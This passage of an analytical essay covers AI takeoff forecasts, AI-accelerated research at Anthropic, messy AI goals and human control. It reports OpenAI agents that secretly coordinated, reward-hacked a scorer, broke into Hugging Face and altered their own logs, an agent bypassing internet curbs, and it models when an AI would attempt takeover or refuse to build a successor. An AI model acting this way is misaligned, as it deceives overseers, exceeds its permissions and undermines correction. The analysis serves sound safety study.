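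These dates don't show how long a superintelligence would take to become hard. The most relevant published work is about what happens once AI does all AI research. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates how far AI could then advance through better software alone.

The model depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is 1, cumulative effort has to double for software quality to double once. If *r* is below 1, effort has to more than double, because good ideas are running out quickly.

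Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. But software that is twice as good also lets the same chips do twice as much research, so each doubling takes this many times as long as the last:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

If the first doubling takes four months, the totals are as follows:

| r | Time for the second doubling | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
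|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 29 months | 98 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 16 months | 25 months |

A small difference in *r* therefore matters much more after ten doublings than after five. When *r* is 1.2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 37 months, which is impossible, so the model also needs a limit on software efficiency. Forethought assumes that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient before reaching that limit, which is 20 to 53 doublings.

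Effective compute, which combines better software with more computing power, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, represent roughly three years of progress. The table shows this taking about two years even at an *r* of 1.2. Forethought thinks a software explosion will probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, but gives only about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten years of progress into that time. Compressing three years into one requires either a larger *r* or a much faster start. At an *r* of 1, each doubling would have to take 1.2 months.

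The model measures years of progress, but nobody knows how many separate the first superintelligence from one that outclasses humanity as a whole. If ten doublings are enough, the table suggests the gap would last two to eight years. Some people expect a shorter gap. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

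### What is r?

Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision gave an *r* of about 1.4, and its preliminary work suggested a somewhat higher value for language models. That would make each doubling faster than the last. But the figure comes from a period when researchers were also getting many more chips, so it may be too high for research on fixed hardware.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how to estimate the same quantity from growth rates. If progress is steady, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured on a logarithmic scale. The estimates they collect for yearly growth in frontier efficiency range from a factor of 2.5, for the main stage of training alone, to a factor of 10, for the whole process. The number of staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of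 two or three a year, and the total stock of chips by a factor of about 3.3.

These figures allow a wide range of values for *r*. It is about 0.8 if efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and effort grows 3.3-fold, and about 3.3 if efficiency grows 10-fold a year and effort only doubles. Most of this range is above 1, but the low and high ends imply very different outcomes.

### The shortage of chips

The usual objection to Forethought's model is that research needs experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, the researchers would have to wait to run experiments.

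More researchers can still help by designing better experiments or getting more out of old results. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. But the MIT study found that most of the past decade's gains came from innovations that help more at large scale, so small experiments might miss the most important ideas. One study of how well extra labour can replace computing power in AI research was inconclusive.

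AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use 50 units of computing, and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of that. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes almost twice as efficient. After that, further improvements to the same stage could save at most another half a unit. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect larger gains in work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, than in designing new architectures.

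AI might also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at everything else. This would delay superintelligence in Bostrom's sense and might leave a very uneven system in charge of building its successors.

The number of chips need not stay fixed, however, because more capable AI brings in revenue that buys more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. Growth in the model became infinite within six years, which is absurd if taken literally but suggests how strong the economic feedback could be. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and one of his co-authors, Parker Whitfill, wrote that the evidence for a bottleneck wasn't overwhelming and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

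### Time horizons

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers its tasks too short to measure time horizons above 16 hours reliably.

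Recent estimates of the doubling time for models' time horizons are around four months. If a model with a 16-hour horizon appeared in spring 2026 and the trend continued, horizons would reach about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, by spring 2028. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on this trend at first. By August it thought the method had huge weaknesses, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

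The measure is also getting less useful at a time when it matters more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR report, describes the abilities that matter for AI research as harder to measure than before.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the horizon charts are badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and found much shorter horizons on real work than on benchmarks. The length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. He blames the choice of tasks, because a benchmark needs answers that a program can mark right or wrong, and much real research has no such answers.

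This is good evidence that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do any two-day job. It is weaker evidence about how fast research is accelerating, because an AI that fails at long projects can still save a researcher hours every day. Naam also had very little data from Anthropic, where METR reported the largest speed-up.

### Whether AI research is already accelerating

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its research that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure needs outside confirmation. It also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the rest of the work took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74) even if Claude's 26% took no time at all.

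Anthropic's published estimates of its overall pace were higher than that but still short of a doubling. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document the company published with the model. The estimate in the later card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times.

The higher figure comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of an AI company's pace so far. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch capabilities index, internal data and about fifteen interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did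 before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which is why Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. They stress that making a company's progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making its employees 1.7 times as productive. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

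The doubling is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier models scored lower than they should have, which would make its later progress look faster. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, which is Naam's complaint about time horizons.

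Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who thinks explaining the speed-up in detail would help other companies go faster too. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

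Better tools could double the speed of research and then leave it at the new speed, so a doubled pace isn't necessarily an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared.

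On Forethought's figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. That raises research productivity by about half if each point adds 9%, and nearly doubles it if each point adds 15%. If *r* in Forethought's model is about 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, so a rise of half isn't enough to keep up, though it would be if *r* were 1.8.

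The estimate predates METR's report, and Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% has been rising. The evidence supports an acceleration, probably caused by AI, but doesn't yet show that it would continue without more chips and people. Superintelligence within a few years is therefore a serious possibility, but the evidence doesn't justify confidently predicting it for 2027.

### How a tangle affects the pace

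Whether the system doing the research is a kludge could matter in several ways, but forecasters mostly ignore this and treat capability as a single number.

An AI with tangled internals would find it hard to edit itself. If it tried to improve its planning by adjusting its own weights, it might damage its arithmetic too, much as changing a single weight distorted the skull pictures. It would first need to understand networks far better than anyone does today, so direct self-redesign would probably come late.

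However, AI companies have been training better networks for years without understanding them. An AI could do the same by improving the training method or the data and leaving the learning to the same opaque process that produced it. The research would be fast, but the AI would have to wait for training runs.

The AI Futures Project added this wait to its model in August, and very fast takeoffs became less likely. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes a delay between an improvement in capability and the faster research that results. If *r* is 1.2 and training prevents any doubling from taking less than three months, ten doublings take 32 months instead of 25. The wait would matter much more with a higher *r*, because later doublings would otherwise take weeks or days.

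Composite systems are easier to change because developers can replace a tool or rewrite a harness without retraining the model. Doing so was enough to greatly change scores on ARC-AGI-3. A company with a thousand linked AI services could improve some of them every day. But the whole collection might also become harder to understand each month, like the old payroll program, so rapid progress in capability could delay any effort to simplify it.

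Training may also make systems more consistent without anyone planning it. If a company trains each new model to finish longer projects, and internal conflict makes projects fail, training will tend to remove only the conflicts that cause failures. The first superintelligence might then be fairly consistent at work and still have a jumble of drives that have never affected its work. Its behaviour could be close to Soares's end state or far from it, and its developers might not know which.

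### Whether a messy AI would build its successor

An AI with goals might decide not to build a more capable successor, even if it is good enough at research to do so. The successor would come from a training process that neither humans nor the AI fully understands. The AI has no separate component containing its goals that it could copy into the successor, and it may not be able to say exactly what those goals are. If the successor had different goals, it would be better than the present AI at achieving them. The AI therefore faces the same problem that humans face with AI. The law professor Peter Salib argued along these lines in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024).

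Suppose an AI expects to achieve 10 units of what it wants if it stays as it is, 100 if it builds a successor that shares its goals, and none if it builds one that doesn't. It should build the successor only if the chance of passing on its goals is above 10%. An AI as pessimistic about alignment as humans usually are might put the chance lower and refuse.

If AIs reasoned this way, the messy stage could last much longer than it does in the feedback model. A superintelligent kludge might stay a kludge until it had solved alignment for itself. The same worry could hold back reflection. In Bensinger's water-making AI, the part that wants heavy water has no reason to approve a reorganisation that may leave light water as the only goal. The parts might prefer to keep compromising rather than risk an overhaul with an unpredictable result.

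The most serious problem with the argument is that the AI may not get to choose whether it is replaced. Infobae reports that Anthropic's researchers use Claude mainly as an assistant, and people still decide to train the next model. If the developers intend to replace the AI next year, it might achieve only 1 unit by remaining as it is, instead of 10. In the example, it should then help build the successor if helping gives it more than a 1% chance of passing on its goals. Competition has a similar effect, because an AI gains little by refusing to build a successor if a rival company's AI builds one anyway.

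An AI could also become more powerful without changing its goals. If it found a way to run ten times faster on the same chips, it would have the same weights and presumably the same drives. So would a thousand copies of it. Bostrom calls these speed and collective superintelligence, and an AI might be able to reach either one without the risk of creating a new mind with different goals. It could then use the extra thinking time to work on alignment. It would still be a messy system, only faster or larger, so this possibility makes a quick rise in capability more likely without shortening the messy stage.

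The argument also assumes that the AI cares about the distant future and thinks clearly about it. An AI that wants only to finish its current task will build a successor if that is the task. A messier system might have no settled goals to protect, or might be overconfident that it can pass its goals on, as human developers might be. An AI is most likely to hold back from building a successor if it is coherent enough to have lasting goals but too messy to transfer them. Nobody knows whether AIs will stay in that condition for long.

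Present AI systems show little sign of withholding effort. If METR is right, AI has made research at Anthropic substantially faster, which would be unlikely if the models were seriously holding back. But AIs that mostly work on short tasks have little reason to hold back, so their cooperation is weak evidence about how a superintelligence with plans of its own would behave.

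## What a messy system means for human control

People will have to direct messy systems for as long as the messy stage lasts. Soares thinks developers will have no good opportunity to correct a system's goal at either the start or the end of the process. At the start, the mind has no separate goal for them to find and change, and by the time it has one, it can stop them from changing it. But a messy system might also be safer than a coherent one with the wrong goal, since a system that undermines its own efforts is less able to outwit people. How much this helps depends on the way in which the system is messy.

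### A mind with no goal to edit

If an AI stored its goal in one place, its developers could in principle read the goal and replace it. If its behaviour comes from a tangled mechanism, they can only train it to behave better and test the result. Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to leave a record of their decisions that people can audit, but they concede that looking inside a model can't yet replace thorough tests of what it does.

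Tests examine an AI's mind as it is now, but Soares expects that mind to change when the AI reflects. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that finds one of its habits is delaying its engineering projects. That habit could be asking permission before it does anything risky. Even if the AI has passed every test, the results don't show whether it will keep the habit.

Carlsmith expects AI motives to stay somewhat strange but thinks they could still be safe, depending on what people want the AI for. He borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between a "sovereign" AI, whose values are so good that people could let it run the future without ever correcting it, and a "corrigible" AI, which has imperfect values but still obeys instructions and accepts correction. Carlsmith grants that small flaws in a sovereign AI's values could be ruinous, because it would push its goals to extremes. He wants people to build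 something closer to the corrigible kind, which mainly has to turn down opportunities to seize power.

In Carlsmith's example, one AI cares about honesty and another cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produced the same behaviour in training. If honesty stops the first AI from lying its way to power, schmonesty may well stop the second. Two people can disagree about honesty in bizarre hypothetical cases and still both be trustworthy. Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats. A program with a slightly odd idea of a cat can label nearly every photograph correctly, but the oddity would probably matter much more if the program tried to create the most catlike image possible.

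Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI with a huge mix of drives will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that whether an AI attempts a takeover also depends on how content it is with its other options, how much it dislikes the methods a takeover would require, and how much it fears failure.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose an AI values its best obedient option at 0, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at −50. Its dislike of the methods costs it another 30 either way. If its chance of success is *p*, the attempt is worth:

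100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) − 30 = 150*p* − 80

The AI will make the attempt only if *p* is above about 53%. Security measures that keep *p* low can therefore make up for imperfect motives. For a hard superintelligence, *p* might be close to 1. The attempt would then be worth 70, and the same dislike of the methods would no longer be enough to deter the AI.

Developers could try to make the dislike stronger. Carlsmith thinks an absolute prohibition would be a mistake, because an AI that must never risk breaking a rule would be too cautious to be useful. He also takes seriously the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. An AI that refuses to lie may find a route to power that involves no lies, and a more capable AI will find more of them.

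Carlsmith is less worried that an AI would drop its scruples just to become more consistent. Minor inconsistencies may barely hinder it, much as an ambitious person usually gains more from a public speaking class than from making their preferences more consistent. But the habit of asking permission greatly hinders an AI that is determined to finish its projects, and Carlsmith agrees that this sort of tension is a real danger. He has a good answer to the claim that strange motives guarantee disaster, but it is less clear that the right motives would survive years of reflection in an AI that also pursues ambitious goals.

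The evidence from existing models is mixed, and Carlsmith thinks pessimists use it selectively, counting each alarming incident as a sign that alignment is hard but not counting the rarity of such incidents as a sign that it is easy. Present models follow instructions fairly well even in situations unlike their training. This is somewhat reassuring about messy systems in general, but these models have had little chance to redesign themselves.

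### Accidents without a plan

Hägele and colleagues suggest that if AI's errors become more incoherent as tasks get harder, AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

Accidental failures are easier to study than deliberate ones because an AI that fails by accident should fail about as often when people are watching as when they aren't. Tests therefore give a fair estimate of the risk. If such an AI performs 30,000 varied test actions without a serious failure, its true failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000 (with 95% confidence). But if an AI is deliberately behaving well during tests, the same results provide almost no evidence about what it will do when it sees a real opportunity to misbehave.

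Even a low rate of serious failures may be too high. A system that takes a million actions a day and fails seriously in 1 of every 10,000 would have 100 serious failures a day. The harm from each failure depends on what the system controls, not on its goals. An AI that runs a chemical plant could poison a town by opening the wrong valve.

The usual remedies come from ordinary safety engineering, such as backups, limits on what one operator can do, and a second check before anything irreversible. Carlsmith similarly argues that if a few copies of an AI that mostly follows instructions go rogue on some very unusual input, people can use the rest to help deal with them. This works best when the copies fail independently, but a thousand copies that receive the same unusual input may all fail together.

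Inconsistent goals also make it harder to correct a system by talking to it. In Bensinger's water-making AI, the part in charge on Monday might agree to a shutdown on Wednesday, but the other part will be in charge by then, and its goals may favor continuing. The operators would need a shutdown switch that worked whichever part was in control.

### Rules for groups of agents

A composite system is the easiest kind to inspect. Its operators can record the messages between its parts, give each part only the access it needs, and turn off one part without retraining the others. Tomašev and colleagues think a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate what passes between the agents even if they can't follow what happens inside them.

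But a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member is safe. Pricing programs, for example, can learn to keep prices high by reacting to each other, without exchanging messages. It may also be unclear who is responsible for a harmful result, which Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands". If the four agents in their financial example publish a false profit figure, the fault could lie with the agent that found the filing, the one that read it, the one that analysed it, or the person who connected them. Company law often avoids this problem by making the firm liable, and Tomašev and colleagues think groups of agents need something similar.

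They propose four layers of defence:

- *Market design.* Agents exchange work inside a closed environment with guarded connections to the outside world. Each agent has a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and automatic "circuit breakers" slow or stop activity that looks abnormal.
- *Baseline agent safety.* Each agent must meet minimum standards before it can join, such as resisting malicious prompts and stopping when an authorised person tells it to.
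- *Monitoring and oversight.* Independent overseers look for dangerous patterns, including tightly connected clusters of agents that may be developing into a more general intelligence.
- *Regulation.* Laws, insurance and international agreements settle who pays for harm and prevent any owner or group of agents from gaining too much power.

An agent might have to put down a deposit before taking on a risky job, and would lose the deposit if an independent overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. An agent that runs code could contact one that holds data only through a monitored gateway. Overseers would keep some of their warning thresholds secret, because agents could learn to stay just below any threshold they knew about.

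How much protection the four layers provide together depends on whether they fail independently. If each one independently missed a tenth of dangerous events, all four together would miss one in 10,000. But if all four relied on the same activity logs and the agents learned to falsify those logs, the four layers might provide little more protection than one.

The scheme also has drawbacks, which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Closing off the environment makes the agents less useful, and they could escape through any opening. Human approval of important actions may fail if agents submit far more requests than people can read. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may prefer agents that skip them. Whoever runs the central infrastructure, whether a person or a group of agents, could use it to take control of everything else. Many of the measures don't exist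 yet in a usable form.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI says the models had reduced safeguards and that the main one involved was an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

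OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, they discovered that they could communicate. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

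METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Earlier reports, such as Fortune (2026) in late July, had said they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and assumed the scorer would also check how they obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to get around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with what they already had.

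The agents' efforts were well organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Agents also joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned work.

The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, reports in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

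The closest match for this incident is reward hacking, which a capable AI can do very consistently. Hundreds of agents kept working towards the same result for days, and their errors were not simply random, so this wasn't an accident of the sort Hägele and colleagues describe. It also doesn't show a mind with a lasting goal of its own, since the agents seemed to be trying to pass a test.

The incident also casts doubt on Drexler's expectation that separate, limited tasks will keep AI systems from acting as one. The agents had many different tasks, but the same scorer would judge them all, which gave them a common interest in fooling it. Most of the activity also came from a single model, and Greenblatt estimates that the other model he mentions, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5%. Agents with independent designs and different scorers might have had less reason to cooperate and more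 reason to report each other.

The attack fits part of Carlsmith's view. He had written earlier that when models misbehaved, they mostly pursued goals people could recognise, often just completing the task, and that is what happened here. But his proposal relies on AIs that refuse to cross certain lines, and hundreds of these agents crossed a line they had noticed for the sake of a test score.

OpenAI could have noticed the danger earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Greenblatt adds that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The monitoring that Tomašev and colleagues propose would probably have picked up 70,000 messages between agents that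 weren't supposed to be able to talk, but this would have helped only if someone was ready to act on the alarm.

The outside investigation was narrow. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions it points out. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

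Nobody outside OpenAI has yet established why the models behaved this way. The Decoder lists the questions METR thinks a full investigation should answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. These questions are hard to answer when the mechanism is tangled, because developers can't simply look up the motive that went wrong.

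### Pauses and a shelved release

Other companies' models have also attacked real targets. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes break-ins during evaluations that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. The human part of this, at least, was closer to an ordinary accident.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, but the problems continued. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run on 20 September got past a restriction on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that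 the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

These decisions show that in 2026 a developer could still halt its systems and withhold a model it didn't trust. They are weaker evidence that it could repair such a model. The September failure may have had a different cause from the July attack, but in both cases an agent got around a restriction meant to contain it, and GPT-6.1 Astra had trouble with limits too. A company that can stop a system but not repair it has some control, but not enough to keep using it safely.

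### Whether the chance to correct it closes too soon

Soares's claim concerns a later stage, when an AI can resist people successfully. So far, the order of events looks better than he fears. People stopped the July agents before they reached that stage, and could read many of their reasons afterwards because the models had reasoned in words. In another way it looks worse, because the agents tried to alter the records that people would use to check their work, even though they had no known goal beyond the test. An AI may therefore begin to interfere with correction long before it becomes coherent.

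In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Asterisk, Clara Collier disputes their claim that humanity will get only one real attempt. She thinks this makes sense only if AI changes so suddenly that nothing people learned from earlier systems still applies. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, people will get more than one try. Collier complains that the book covers fast takeoff in just two sentences of its introduction and never defends the idea. She also finds it suspicious that MIRI's conclusion has not changed with the technology. In 2006, Yudkowsky expected AIs to have alien values even though he thought people would write them by hand. In the book, he and Soares expect the same thing partly because developers now grow AIs.

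*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply by a writer at MIRI, denies that the book's argument needs a sudden jump. In the book's story, the AI can't improve itself much until it has taken control. The reply compares the problem to an asteroid discovered too late for a second mission. Engineers would know a lot from earlier spaceflights but would have only one chance to deflect it. Similarly, failures with weaker AIs are useful practice, but on an easier problem. They may also not show the most important behaviour, because an AI that couldn't take over the world has no reason to plan a takeover.

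In the comments, Collier accepted that she had been wrong to say the argument required a runaway intelligence explosion. She still thought it needed a large gap between the first dangerous AI and those before it. The book claims that everyone would die, and she doesn't see how anyone could be sure of that unless practice on the earlier AIs was nearly worthless. She also doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. One might need new biological weapons, for example, and developing them could require slow experiments however clever the AI was. People might therefore live for some time alongside AIs that surpassed human experts but couldn't defeat humanity.

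Much of this dispute is about what counts as a try. There can be only one first encounter with an AI that is able to take over, but there may be many useful rehearsals before it. The risk depends on how much changes between the last rehearsal and that encounter. Suppose ten things change, and any of them would be fatal if people weren't ready for it. If they have an independent 95% chance of being ready for each one, they have about a 60% chance of being ready for all ten. If the chance for each is 80%, the chance for all ten falls to about 11%. Collier is right that such numbers don't make disaster certain, but the reply is also right that gradual progress doesn't make success likely. People would face more changes at once after a sudden jump, so the speed of progress matters on either view.

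Carlsmith hopes to get help from the AIs themselves before that encounter. If systems of intermediate ability followed instructions about as reliably as today's chatbots do, they could do a great deal of research on making their successors safe. Their motives would only need to be good enough for the tasks and opportunities that people actually gave them. Because depending on such AIs is dangerous, he would still want people to move on from it quickly.

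The length of this period matters because investigating failures takes time. METR's three investigators first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July. They took four weeks and about $400,000 worth of computing to produce a preliminary account of one week's behaviour, which they published on 26 August. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and the developer then has to find a remedy and test it.

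If finding, understanding and fixing a serious fault takes three months, three years with near-human systems would allow twelve rounds of this, and six months would allow two. Some of the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 imply a period closer to six months, unless developers or governments slow development. AI could shorten each round, as Carlsmith hopes, but METR's experience suggests that people would first need reliable AI investigators.

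Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. If she is right, developers whose fixes haven't worked can't count on finding out from another failure this visible and recoverable.
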